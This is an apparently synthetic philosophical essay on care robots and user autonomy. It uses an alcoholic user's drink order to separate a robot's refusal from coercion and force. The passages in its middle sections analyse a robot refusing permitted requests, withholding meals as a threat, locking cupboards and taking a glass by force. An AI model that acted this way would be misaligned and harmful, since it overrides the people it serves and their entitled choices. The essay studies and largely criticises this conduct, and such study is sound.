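# Respect for user autonomy in service robots: refusing an order and coercing the user

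## What service robots do and what it means to decide for oneself

A service robot is a machine that does useful work for people outside industrial production. It may clean a floor, carry a tray to a bedside or steady someone getting out of a chair. Most of the time, the person it serves and the people who look after her want the same things from it. User autonomy becomes a problem when they want different things and she gives the robot an order that would harm her and nobody else. The robot could obey, refuse, press her to choose differently or block her way. Whether its response respects her autonomy depends largely on where declining to help a person ends and coercing her begins. Coercion is the use of a threat that leaves a person no reasonable alternative.

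The usual definition of a service robot comes from ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021). It covers any robot, in personal or professional use, that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. Examples of personal tasks include serving items, physical support, grooming, cooking and cleaning. Robots that their makers intend as medical electrical equipment form a separate class, so a surgical robot is not a service robot, but a robot that brings a hospital patient her slippers is. Writers on ageing more often use the term "care robot", which *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) defines as a robot that caregivers or the people in their care use directly to meet care needs.

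### What the machines can do in 2026

Nearly all the service robots that people own do one kind of housework. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports in its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) that manufacturers sold close to 20.1 million consumer service robots in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks. It registered only 536 sales of robots for care at home. Its count may miss some makers, but care robots, the subject of most of the ethical literature, are plainly still rare in private homes.

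Institutions are further along. Hospitals used delivery robots to bring food and medication to patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Li notes. An eldercare centre that opened in Beijing in March 2026 has deployed 43 different robots, including a robot chef, a delivery robot that takes trays to the dining area and massage robots with silicone-tipped arms, according to The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*. The centre has since withdrawn about ten of them for changes after complaints and suggestions from users. Global Times' *How large is China’s companion robot market?* reports that a wheeled humanoid at a nursing home in Shenzhen delivers necessities to residents' rooms, folds clothes and tidies tables. This account is probably flattering, because the newspaper is state-run and relied on the home's own management.

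A private home is harder, because no two are alike and each changes from day to day. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco company that is relying on humanoids to handle the clutter that earlier machines could not. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour for this kind of cleaning. The Chinese start-up GigaAI has shown a two-armed robot on wheels that fries eggs, loads a washing machine and makes a bed. It planned to send the first 100 units to its own employees' homes and to start selling the robot in June 2027 for about $15,000. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* describes those plans but also quotes Mark Rolston, who has designed a humanoid himself and expects that any such robot entering a home in 2026 "won't get anything done". ABC News'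 *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream", but reports that some developers are getting closer.

People control some of these robots remotely. IFR's *Service robots* explains that the federation's statistics include systems operated entirely by remote control, and Fast Company warns that an impressive demonstration may depend on a hidden operator in a VR headset. When a remote operator refuses to pick up the bottle, one person is refusing another, which ethicists have long studied. The newer problem is refusal by a robot whose software makes the decision without a human operator.

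### User, owner and deployer

The user, the owner and the deployer of a robot are easy to confuse because one person usually fills all three roles with a robot vacuum cleaner. The user is the person the robot serves and takes orders from. The owner is whoever bought it. The deployer places the robot with the user and sets its rules, and could be a daughter who worries about her father, a clinic that sends a patient home with a robot, or an insurer.

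At one eldercare centre in Beijing, the user is easy to distinguish from the organisations that provide the robots. The local government funds and oversees the centre, a private company runs it, and a state-backed enterprise chooses the robots from the products of 24 robotics firms. The user is a 71-year-old woman surnamed Wang, whom The Straits Times found lying face down under a massage robot. She did not buy the robot or write its rules. If it stopped and would not continue, the reason would be a decision somebody else had made beforehand.

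Engineers also use the term "operator", which the draft revision of the vocabulary, ISO (2025), defines as the person designated to change the robot's parameters and programs and to start, monitor and stop it. The operator may be the user, but may equally be a nurse or a technician, in which case the person who lives with the robot cannot switch it off.

### Autonomy, and two things that are not autonomy

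A person has autonomy when she governs her own life by her own decisions. Medical ethics needs a more exact definition, because a doctor has to know whether she must accept a patient's refusal. Many clinicians now use the analysis of the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in which a choice is autonomous if the person makes it intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influence. A patient who signs a consent form in a language she cannot read lacks understanding, and one who signs because her son has threatened to stop visiting is under controlling influence. An autonomous choice need not be wise, which causes much of the difficulty with service robots, because most orders worth refusing are unwise but may still be autonomous.

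Respecting autonomy also involves actively helping people. In the version of the principle that Beauchamp developed with James Childress, which Li summarises, respect means not deceiving people, keeping their confidences, asking for consent before a medical intervention and helping them make decisions. A robot that silently brought whatever its user asked for would meet only part of this principle, because it would not help the user decide.

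Roboticists use "autonomy" in a different sense. ISO defines it as a robot's ability to perform its intended tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. A vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and returns to its charger has plenty of autonomy in this sense, but it has no life of its own to govern. To avoid confusion, it is best to keep "autonomy" for people and say that a machine works unattended.

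Autonomy is more easily confused with independence, and people in care settings do this all the time. *Older adult health and primary care*, an interview study with health professionals, recorded both usages. A nurse described autonomy as going to the market, paying the bills and taking a shower without depending on anyone. A geriatrician instead described it as a matter of deciding, and said a patient who depends physically on someone else can still have all of it. The geriatrician's usage is better for thinking about robots. Independence means being able to do things without help. A woman who needs two people to get her out of bed has very little independence, but she may still decide when she gets up, what she wears and whether she takes her tablets.

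Respecting a person's decisions can conflict with protecting their independence. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) describes Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves about. She finds walking uncomfortable and is afraid of falling, so she sends her robot to the kitchen for drinks, although her nurse wants her to walk there with the robot and let it carry the glass back. If the robot always fetches the drinks, it follows Marie's decision but lets her lose, over months, the strength to manage without it. It can protect her independence by refusing, but then it goes against what she has decided.

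### Deciding and carrying out

The account so far is incomplete, because a person who decides freely but cannot act on her decisions does not seem to govern much of her life. In 1988 the bioethicist Bart Collopy argued that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can arise when people miss distinctions within the concept, and he set out six such distinctions. The first is between decisional autonomy and executional autonomy. As Li reports the definitions, decisional autonomy is the ability and freedom to make one's own choices without external coercion, and executional autonomy is the ability and freedom to carry them out.

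A man who has lost the use of his arms may want to eat the fish on his plate first and leave the potatoes. He has made his decision, but whether it is carried out depends on the carer holding the fork, who may be in a hurry or may think he ought to eat his potatoes. My Spoon, a feeding robot that Li discusses, lets him steer the spoon with a joystick to the piece he wants, then picks it up and brings it to his mouth. This greatly increases his executional autonomy but perhaps not his independence, since he would go hungry if the machine broke. A person can therefore have executional autonomy with help, provided that the help follows that person's decision.

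Li adds that someone who can never act on her wishes may in time lose control over her decisions as well. Li gives no measurements to support this, so it is speculative, but it is easy to believe of a man whose carer has ignored his wishes about the potatoes for a year.

Few things separate the ability to decide from the ability to carry out a decision as sharply as frailty does. Health Care Ethics USA describes the elderly patient who can decide but lacks "executional capacity" as one of the greatest challenges that care providers face. One reason is probably that others can easily overrule such a patient by not doing what she asks, without arguing or using force.

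Two of Collopy's other distinctions matter for robots. The first is between direct autonomy, which is deciding and acting for oneself, and delegated autonomy, which is authorising someone else to decide or act. Li applies this to KOMPAÏ, a robot with a walking frame that monitors its user and may suggest that she stay indoors. If she has chosen to rely on its judgement about such risks, she exercises her autonomy by following the suggestion. If its sensors misjudge the path and it keeps her in needlessly, she loses some autonomy. The second distinction is between immediate and long-range autonomy, where what a person decides today can conflict with her ability to keep making decisions in later years.

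### Emma and the drink

A 2015 reader poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on robot ethics and policy, used a case that brings these distinctions together. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can no longer fetch objects or cook for herself because of her age and poor health. A care robot in her house does these things for her. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking to keep her condition from getting worse, but she orders the robot to fetch her an alcoholic drink.

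Emma's executional autonomy over drink depends entirely on the robot. Marie could walk to the kitchen if she had to, and a refusal might even benefit her by making her walk. Emma cannot walk there, so a refusal preserves no ability of hers and may determine whether she drinks at all. The doctor has given advice, which leaves the decision with the patient. A robot programmed to enforce that advice would turn it into an order the doctor did not give.

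Emma's decisional autonomy is less clear. Nothing in the case suggests that she is confused or misinformed, but a craving might count as a controlling influence, in which case her order fails Faden and Beauchamp's test. The order might also reflect the settled preference of a woman who has weighed the risks. The description is consistent with both readings. It also omits who placed the robot with her and whether she agreed to any rules when it arrived. Robohub lists the patient herself, a doctor or hospital, and a worried relative among the possible buyers.

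### Asimov's two clauses

Emma's problem appeared earlier in fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics appeared together in his 1942 story "Runaround", and the first two contain the same competing demands as her case. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.

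The exception allows the robot to refuse Emma's order if the drink will harm her, because the order then conflicts with the First Law and the robot no longer has a duty to obey. This applies even when the person giving the order is the one it would harm, so the robot would treat an order to pour its user a whisky the same way as an order to poison a neighbour.

The First Law's inaction clause goes much further. Suppose a visitor has left a bottle on the table beside Emma's chair. She doesn't need the robot's help to drink, so it has no order to refuse. But if it stands by while she drinks, it allows her to come to harm, which the First Law forbids. It has to take the bottle away or hold her wrist, even if she tells it to stop, because obedience ranks second. Her wishes count under the Laws only when she gives an order, and preventing harm takes priority over any order.

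Asimov said that he added the inaction clause because of a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which the reader must not kill but need not strive "officiously to keep alive". In his story "Little Lost Robot", the clause makes robots rush in to rescue people working near radiation, even though the doses are safe for a limited time, and the robots ruin their own positronic brains. The solution in the story is to build a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids harming a human being but doesn't mention inaction. Such a robot, however, could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it was able to catch it, and then not catch it. Under the shortened law, the robot in Emma's living room would leave the bottle alone, but it would also have no reason to call an ambulance if she collapsed, unless somebody had ordered it to.

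## How refusing an order differs from coercing the person

A robot refuses an order when it understands the order and could carry it out, but does not. If it does not bring Emma her whisky because its battery is flat, or because it has to finish helping her out of the bath first, it has not refused.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects ten examples of machines that do not follow orders. In two of them, a household robot is unable to bring a sandwich, once because its battery is empty and once because there is no food in the house. In another, a nurse robot leaves a patient's request for water because someone nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. If the robot brings the water afterwards, it has only delayed the order. In an example close to Emma's, a robot refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic.

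The user needs to know whether the robot is unable to carry out her order, delaying it or refusing it. She can restock an empty cupboard or wait out a delay, but after a refusal she has to argue, ask somebody else or go without. If the robot answers "later" every time she asks for whisky, it is refusing, and she may spend the evening waiting when she could have phoned a neighbour.

Emma may end up sober whether the robot refuses her order or coerces her. A robot that refuses withholds its own help with one thing, while a robot that coerces her uses something else she wants or fears to change her choice.

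### Nozick's account of coercion

Modern work on coercion mostly starts from "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who looked for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Suppose a daughter cooks for her father and wants him to stop drinking. In the simplified version of Nozick's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, she coerces him into not drinking if and only if:

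1. she aims to keep him from choosing to drink;
2. she communicates a claim to him;
3. the claim is that if he drinks, she will do something that makes drinking less desirable to him than not drinking, such as leaving him without dinner;
4. he finds the claim credible;
5. he does not drink;
6. part of his reason for not drinking is to make it less likely that she will do what she announced.

The sixth condition excludes people who comply for a reason other than the threat. If the father doesn't care about his dinner but stops drinking because he sees how upset his daughter is, she has threatened him without coercing him. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, gives a similar case and explains two more requirements from Nozick's full list. One is that the person must recognise the threat. If a man hears "One more step, and you are dead!" and stands still because he thinks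 it is a warning about a loose rock overhead, the speaker has not coerced him, even if the speaker was threatening to shoot.

The other requirement is especially useful for separating refusal from coercion. Suppose a listener tells a speaker that he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word. The speaker may well stop, but Nozick denies that this is coercion, because a speaker who carried on would go unheard and be no worse off than if he had kept quiet. The same applies when a robot tells Emma that it will not bring whisky if she asks for it. She may give up asking, but if she did ask, the only consequence would be that the robot refused.

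Nozick also distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who makes a threat decides on the consequence partly to make the choice they oppose less attractive. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail is giving a warning, because she would fail him for poor work anyway. Suppose a robot tells Emma that it will not walk her to the bathroom after she has been drinking. This is a warning if the deployer set the rule because the robot cannot safely hold someone unsteady, but a threat if the deployer set it to make drinking unpleasant, even though the robot's words are the same. A rule that exists for safety but that the robot announces to deter her is harder to classify, and the handout treats a parallel case, about an employer and a union vote, as disputed.

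The fifth condition means that coercion has to succeed. If the father drinks anyway and goes hungry, his daughter has only attempted to coerce him. Most theorists agree with Nozick on this, according to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*. But a threat's success may depend only on the mood of the person threatened, so some writers use "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt itself. Coerciveness is the better concern for a robot's designer, since the software will issue the same threat every evening whether or not the user gives in.

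### Threats, offers and baselines

The third condition is a problem because an ordinary sale also meets it. A salesman who provides a holiday only if the customer pays is attaching an unwelcome consequence to not paying. To tell a threat from an offer, philosophers compare the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, meaning what she could normally or rightly expect. A robber makes a threat because his victim will be hurt if she keeps her wallet, whereas people normally keep their wallets unharmed. The salesman makes an offer, since it is normal for a customer who keeps his money to get no holiday. Similarly, a robot that promises to read to Emma for an hour if she skips the whisky makes an offer, provided it does not usually read to her. If it makes her usual dinner depend on skipping the whisky, it makes a threat.

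What a person normally gets may differ from what she ought to get. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating at all. Nozick says that when these baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. This matters for robots because a deployer can shape what a user normally gets. If Emma's robot has withheld dinner whenever there was drink in the house since the day it arrived, she has come to expect it, but her expectation does not turn the threat into an offer.

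A habit can also work in the user's favour. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug supplier starts demanding that his regular customer beat someone up in return for the drug. Nozick counts this as a threat to withhold the drug, because the customer could expect it on the usual terms, whereas the same proposal from a stranger would only be an offer. The *Coercion* handout disagrees and compares the supplier to a shop that raises the price of bread, which may be unfair but threatens nobody. On Nozick's view, a robot that has brought Emma whisky every evening for a year and now demands that she do her exercises first is threatening her, while on the handout's view it has made her a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), a second handout from the same course, describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's intermediate position. He agrees that a merchant who raises his prices is not threatening anyone,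 but thinks a supplier does make a threat when he withholds goods from a buyer who depends on him unless the buyer pays an exploitative price.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard on coercion, sets two conditions. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer would make the person worse off than she ought to be if she refused. Wertheimer thinks this often depends on her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A robot that threatened to switch off Emma's radio might meet the first condition, but it would not have coerced her, because she could easily keep her bottle and sit in silence.

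The first test depends on what the user is entitled to. Emma has a right to dinner if a clinic has committed to feeding her and uses the robot to do it, but she may not if a neighbour lends her his robot as a favour. The same words from the robot could therefore be coercive in the first case and not in the second.

Wertheimer's approach has another problem. On his account a legitimate proposal does not coerce, so anyone who thinks a clinic may rightly withhold dinner from an alcoholic must also deny that the clinic is coercing her. Other theorists find this implausible. Kiener reports that they think a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, however justified the officer may be. Joan McGregor focuses on power rather than baselines. On her account, one party can coerce another if the weaker party depends on the stronger, for instance because there is nobody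 else to turn to, and the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers a serious evil, such as loss of health. The stronger party coerces the weaker if it takes advantage of this power. Emma's dependence on the robot for food would satisfy both of McGregor's conditions.

### Where force comes in

All of these accounts concern proposals, which work by giving a person a reason to choose differently. Force acts on her body or blocks her movement, so her choice no longer matters. Nozick left force out of his analysis. Some theorists think this was a mistake, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas took imprisonment as the model case of coercion. Kiener covers both proposals and force by distinguishing "volitional" coercion, in which the victim acts to avoid harm, from "physical" coercion, in which someone may simply act on the victim.

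It is clearest to use "coercion" for threats and "force" for a robot's grip on someone's wrist, though the exact labels matter little. Having two words helps because a person can defy a threat and take the consequences, but can't defy the grip.

### Five responses to Emma

Suppose first that the robot declines to bring the whisky. Emma can still ask it for anything else, phone a neighbour or have a shop deliver a bottle. The robot has demanded nothing from her and attached no penalty to her order, so it has neither coerced nor forced her. This remains true if nobody else is available and the refusal determines whether she drinks, or if the robot has brought her whisky every evening until now. In the second case she is worse off than she expected, but the robot is not pressuring her to do anything in return. A refusal that is not coercive can still wrong her, as paternalism by omission.

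If the robot declines and argues, she still has all the same options, though she also has to listen to the robot. It might remind her of what the doctor said, or ask whether she would like tea. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic attack on compelling people for their own good, John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is a good reason for reasoning with him or entreating him, but does not justify compelling him or "visiting him with any evil" if he chooses otherwise. Philosophers who use "coercion" in its narrower sense likewise exclude disapproval and wheedling; an argument becomes coercive only if it includes a threat.

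The next response includes a threat. A visitor has left a bottle by Emma's chair, and the robot refuses every other service until she tells it to pour the bottle away. This is conditional service, in which the robot does what she asks only if she first does something else. She can still keep the bottle, but then she gets no dinner, no water and no help to reach the bathroom. If she believes the robot and gives up the bottle to get her dinner, she meets Nozick's conditions for the person under threat. The case also meets Wertheimer's tests, assuming that she is entitled to the care and has no other way to get it. If a carer is due in twenty minutes, she has a reasonable alternative and the case fails the second test.

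David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building the boats that would let her leave. He argues that we should compare her position with the one she would be in without the employer's interference. This suggests a reply to the objection that the robot leaves Emma no worse off than if she had never had one. Her family may have cancelled her home help when the robot arrived. If they did, the arrangement that brought in the robot also removed the person who would otherwise have cooked her dinner.

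Locking the cupboard is harder to classify. The robot makes no demand of Emma, so it isn't coercing her, and she could not have walked to the cupboard anyway. She can still have a new bottle delivered. But the whisky in the cupboard belongs to her, and a neighbour who drops in can no longer pour her a drink from it. The lock therefore obstructs other people's help, whereas a refusal withdraws only the robot's own. Lucas defined force partly as preventing someone, in spite of all his efforts, from doing what he could otherwise have done by himself alone. If a user can walk to the cupboard and tries to open it, the lock fits that description, even though the robot has not touched her.

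Finally, the robot takes the glass from Emma's hand while she is drinking. This is physical force, and it does not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion because it gives her no choice to make. She can still complain, call someone or ask for tea. But if she sees the arm coming and puts the glass down to avoid a struggle, she has acted on a threat of force, and the case is closer to coercion.

### Counting the options

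One might replace these definitions with a simpler rule, that a refusal removes one option and coercion leaves only one. Suppose Emma can ask for ten things, each with a different outcome. If the robot refuses to bring whisky, she still has nine options, but if it carries her to bed and holds her there, she has only one.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that robots should protect a quantity that turns such counts into a scale. "Empowerment" is the influence that an agent's possible actions have on what it can later perceive. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula for a single step:

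E = max I(S; A)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent perceives afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions because the quantity reflects what *Keep Your Options Open* calls "potential" influence, which doesn't depend on what the agent actually does.

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In a deterministic world, an action always has the same result, so the second term is zero. The first term is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ of their number. Emma's empowerment is therefore log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if the robot always obeys, log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if it refuses her whisky, and log₂ 1, or 0 bits, if it holds her in bed. These numbers come from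 an invented list of requests and do not measure any real user's freedom.

The measure does capture some kinds of interference. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's path. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass, and low when it stands right next to her and gets in her way. An option also counts toward empowerment even if nobody uses it. Salge and Polani describe an agent that prefers to be able to jump off a cliff but never jumps, and Emma might similarly want whisky in the house without drinking it.

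Counting options does not work as a test for coercion, though. If the robot takes the glass from Emma's hand, she loses the whisky but keeps the other nine options, so the score is 3.17 bits, the same as if the robot had politely declined to fetch it. Threats do not fit the rule either. A robber's victim has two options, because she can hand over her wallet or keep it and get shot. She has only one if unreasonable options don't count, but deciding which options are unreasonable requires the same judgement as Wertheimer's second test.

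Counting also gives every option the same weight. If Emma's robot refuses to bring water, she loses 0.15 bits, the same as when it refuses to bring whisky, although she cannot fetch water herself and could become seriously ill without it. Adding trivial options makes the loss look even smaller. If the robot also offered ninety radio stations, she would lose only 0.014 bits when it refused her water. HRI Value Compass' *Agency* adopts a better standard from the ethicist Carina Prunkl, for whom agency requires "meaningful options" that let people make choices of practical import to their lives. Counting options does not show which ones are meaningful in this sense.

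Salge and Polani acknowledge that the result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks and which differences between outcomes it considers. Fetching whisky keeps one more outcome within Emma's reach over an evening, but two years of heavy drinking may put many others out of reach. Someone has to choose the period, and that choice largely determines whether the robot fetches the whisky.

### Who coerces when a robot does it

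Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only a person or a group can coerce. A snowstorm that keeps Emma's neighbour from the shop does not coerce anyone. A robot that withholds Emma's dinner has no intentions of its own, so it might seem that the robot does not coerce her either and is merely an unfortunate circumstance.

But somebody usually chose the circumstance. Suppose a clinic has set the robot to withhold meals until the patient gives up her bottle. The clinic chose that consequence to stop her drinking, and it uses the robot to deliver the threat and carry it out. The clinic is still the one making the threat, so it meets Nozick's conditions for the coercer just as it would if it had sent her a letter.

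Scott Anderson also supports this view in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, arguing that coercion originates in the coercer's powers and intentions, and that the powers need not be the coercer's own. A robber with an imitation gun relies on what people know about real ones. Coercers generally have to take steps to gain power over others, such as acquiring a weapon, and putting a robot in charge of a frail woman's meals can be such a step. Slavkovik and colleagues treat machines as tools that extend the will of persons, so when the robot leaves Emma hungry, it extends the will of whoever set the rule.

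The coercer may be the maker or the deployer. If the maker offers conditional service as a setting and a daughter switches it on for her father, she is the one who intends to pressure him, although the maker gave her the means. If the maker builds the rule into every robot and tells no one, the maker is the coercer, and the family has threatened nobody. The maker can coerce Emma without ever having heard of her, just as a legislature can threaten people with prison without having heard of most of them.

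The argument is weakest where nobody chose the threat. A deployer might instruct a robot to reduce Emma's drinking, and the robot might learn by trial and error that she drinks less when dinner is late. Emma is under the same pressure as before, but no one decided to put her under it. On Anderson's account, there would be no coercer. On Joel Feinberg's account, which is based on the pressure on the victim, her choice comes closer to being unfree, though he too assumes that someone has deliberately taken control of her options. The deployer may only have been careless at first, but once they can see from the logs what the robot is doing and leave it running, the late dinners are their threat.

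## Why a refusal can still violate autonomy

When Emma's robot declines to bring her whisky, it may fail to respect her autonomy even though it makes no threat and does not touch her. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that coercion is not what makes it wrong to overrule people for their own good. He takes an example from the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, in which a government offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, believing that they would then lead happier lives. The offer is paternalistic even though nobody has to accept it and everyone has one more option than before.

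Paternalism means replacing a person's judgement with one's own, for her own good, on a matter that is hers to decide. Cornell thinks it is wrong for the same reason an insult is, because it implies that the person cannot judge well for herself. A refusal can imply this as clearly as locking a door can. If the robot tells Emma that she shouldn't be drinking, it conveys somebody's opinion of her, whereas telling her that it cannot carry glass only gives her information about the robot.

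Cornell's account may not explain why a refusal would matter much to a user who doesn't care what a clinic thinks of her. Four other arguments are meant to show that the refusal wrongs her in some other way. They concern the withholding of help, her dependence on the robot, the robot's similarity to a tool, and the power of whoever writes the robot's rules.

### Paternalism by omission

In a 2000 essay on contract law, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin defined paternalism so that failing to do something can count. As Groll reports in *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), she holds that one party, A, is paternalistic toward another, B, if A's action or omission:

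1. aims to affect B, or the area in which B may legitimately act, or aims to avoid such an effect;
2. puts A's judgement or agency in place of B's;
3. concerns B's own interests or other matters that are legitimately under B's control;
4. rests on A's belief that A's judgement or agency in these matters is, or probably is, better than B's in some respect.

Suppose a clinic has set Emma's robot to refuse to bring her alcohol because the clinic thinks she would be better off without it. The clinic aims to change what she drinks, and it replaces her judgement with its own on a matter under her control because it believes it knows better. All four conditions hold, even though the robot has done nothing except refuse.

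Almost everyone else who writes on paternalism adds that A must be acting for B's good. If the deployer is an insurer that wants to save on hospital bills, its rule would not be paternalistic in this usual sense, but Emma would hardly feel more respected.

The argument from omission has three premises. First, Emma is entitled to decide whether she drinks, assuming that her craving has not impaired her capacity to decide. Second, a clinic that has the robot refuse for her own good substitutes its judgement for hers. Third, substituting one's own judgement for a competent adult's fails to respect that adult's autonomy, whether one does it by acting or by withholding help. If all three are true, the refusal violates Emma's autonomy even though it involves no threat or force.

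The premise about withholding help is the weak one, even though people seem to have no claim to others' help in harming themselves, and a friend who will not pour Emma a drink appears to be within his rights. Groll tests this intuition with a pair of cases. Fatima is losing her hearing from going to loud concerts without the earplugs her doctors advise. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her driving to the next concert. In the second, she could get there only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Locking Emma's whisky away resembles hiding Fatima's keys, while declining to fetch it resembles Rob hiding his own. Groll suspects that Joel Feinberg, a leading critic of paternalism, would have seen no interference in the second case, because Rob does not limit Fatima's liberty.

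Groll himself thinks that Rob wrongs her in both cases. He proposes that competent people have a right that no one else act solely, or overridingly, for their good without their authorisation, which is often implicit. People who give presents or throw surprise parties can usually assume it, and partners in a close relationship allow each other considerable leeway. Students authorise a professor to run a course partly for their good, so she can demand a draft they would rather not write. Violating the right always counts against an act but does not always make it wrong overall.

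If Groll is correct, much depends on who deployed the robot. A daughter who has looked after her father for years may have some leeway to say no to him about his drinking, but a clinic has none unless the patient granted it, for instance by agreeing to the rule when the robot arrived. Some philosophers doubt that the right exists, however, and Groll concedes that a full defence would have to explain where it comes from.

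Another reply to the objection does not need this right. A friend who declines to pour may simply want to avoid taking part in Emma's drinking, not to manage it. He is then protecting his own agency. Groll notes that if Rob has this motive, hiding his own keys may not be straightforwardly paternalistic, and Shiffrin used a similar idea to defend courts that decline to enforce exploitative contracts. The robot has no conscience and no friendship with Emma, so it cannot use the excuse that makes the friend's refusal acceptable.

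Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, would dispute this, because he thinks a machine can be an agent if people can reasonably explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, explains that its joints are starting to rust and that a mechanic has advised it to avoid water. An owner who can routinely talk to the robot like this may regard it as an agent, and if he chooses to treat it as one, he owes it the respect due to agents. This test is now much easier to pass because conversational software has improved greatly since 2018.

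Hooker's argument gives the robot some claim to refuse, but probably not a strong one. His robot avoids washing dishes to protect its joints, but fetching whisky wouldn't damage it. The deployer could program it to object to Emma's drinking, and Hooker would accept the objection as the robot's own reason, because people also get their reasons from nature and society. But he doubts that anyone has duties to machines for the sake of their welfare. The robot would therefore lose little by complying, whereas a friend who poured the drink might feel guilty for years.

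A better objection appeals to the deployer's conscience. A daughter may hate that the robot she bought brings her father his whisky. One way to test her motive is to ask whether she would mind if a neighbour brought the bottle instead. If she wouldn't, she is declining to take part, as a friend might. If she would want to stop the neighbour too, she is trying to control her father's drinking, and the argument from omission applies to her.

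### When the robot is the only way to act

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says an omission can also be paternalistic, but only if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy. He finds this condition the hardest to pin down. A father who doubts that one of his children can handle money might leave it to another child, with instructions to use it for the first. Dworkin does not think this interferes with the first child's liberty, because that child had no legal claim to the money. He leaves open whether a wife interferes with her husband's liberty if she hides her sleeping pills because he could be suicidal.

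The argument from dependence suggests that we can decide such cases by asking what the person can still do without the robot's help. Suppose a neighbour of Emma's has the same robot with the same rule. When it refuses to bring him whisky, he walks to the cupboard and pours his own, so the refusal delays him by a minute. Emma cannot do this, so if nobody else is there to help, the refusal stops her as surely as a locked door would stop him. Since autonomy includes carrying out decisions with help, the refusal interferes with her autonomy if a locked door would interfere with his.

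One could object that Emma's frailty took this option away and the robot merely fails to restore it. A shopkeeper who closes at six also leaves her without whisky, but does not violate her autonomy. The argument also seems to imply that the more helpless someone is, the less her carers may refuse her, so that they could never refuse someone who is completely helpless.

Both points count against a general duty to help. But Emma's claim is on whoever has taken on the job of acting for her, which the shopkeeper never did. A family that installs a robot and cancels her home help has decided how she will get things, so it cannot then treat the robot's help as a favour. Human carers would also keep most of their reasons for refusing, since they get tired, have other people to look after and may object on grounds of conscience. None of these reasons applies to a robot standing idle in the kitchen.

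The argument weakens as Emma gains other ways to get whisky. If she can phone a shop and have a bottle delivered, she waits an hour and pays a delivery charge. If the robot also makes her calls and refuses to place the order, she again has no way to get whisky. A designer therefore cannot judge a refusal on its own, because several refusals that each look harmless can together amount to a ban.

There is a little evidence that people who depend on others value control over the help they receive. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed nine patients with severe upper-body mobility problems at a geriatric and palliative care hospital in Barcelona. A robot called Nyam fed each patient yogurt at snack time on five days. In one version it brought the spoon when the patient pressed a button, in another when the patient looked at its sensors, and in a third it also spoke. Nyam did little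 to make the patients independent, but they reported greater well-being and a stronger sense of autonomy.

This fits the idea that someone can exercise autonomy through a machine she depends on. But the study was very small, two of its three authors helped build the robot, and it did not test what happens when a robot refuses. A nurse, a health assistant and a roboticist were also in the room at each meal. Vallès-Peris and colleagues think the effect on autonomy came from this whole network of care, not just the robot. If so, the same refusal would matter less on a ward, where the patient can ask the nurse, than in Emma's living room at nine in the evening.

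### A helper or a tool

Someone who straps down a man's arm as he reaches for a glass interferes with the man himself. Most people would say the same of someone who switches off his wheelchair, because he uses it to go where he has decided to go. The argument from the tool applies this reasoning to service robots. If a device carries out a person's decisions where her body no longer can, obstructing the device obstructs her. A robot that fetches what Emma asks for is such a device, so a deployer who makes it refuse is interfering with her own action, which is worse than declining to help with it. Someone who programmed a wheelchair to stop outside every pub because the rider's doctor had advised him to give up drinking would be interfering with the rider in the same way.

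One objection is that tools have safety limits and nobody feels violated by them. A magnet holds Nyam's spoon so that it comes off in a collision, and the arm stops if the torque gets too high. A wheelchair has a top speed. If these limits are acceptable, a robot's refusal to carry whisky might be just another safety limit.

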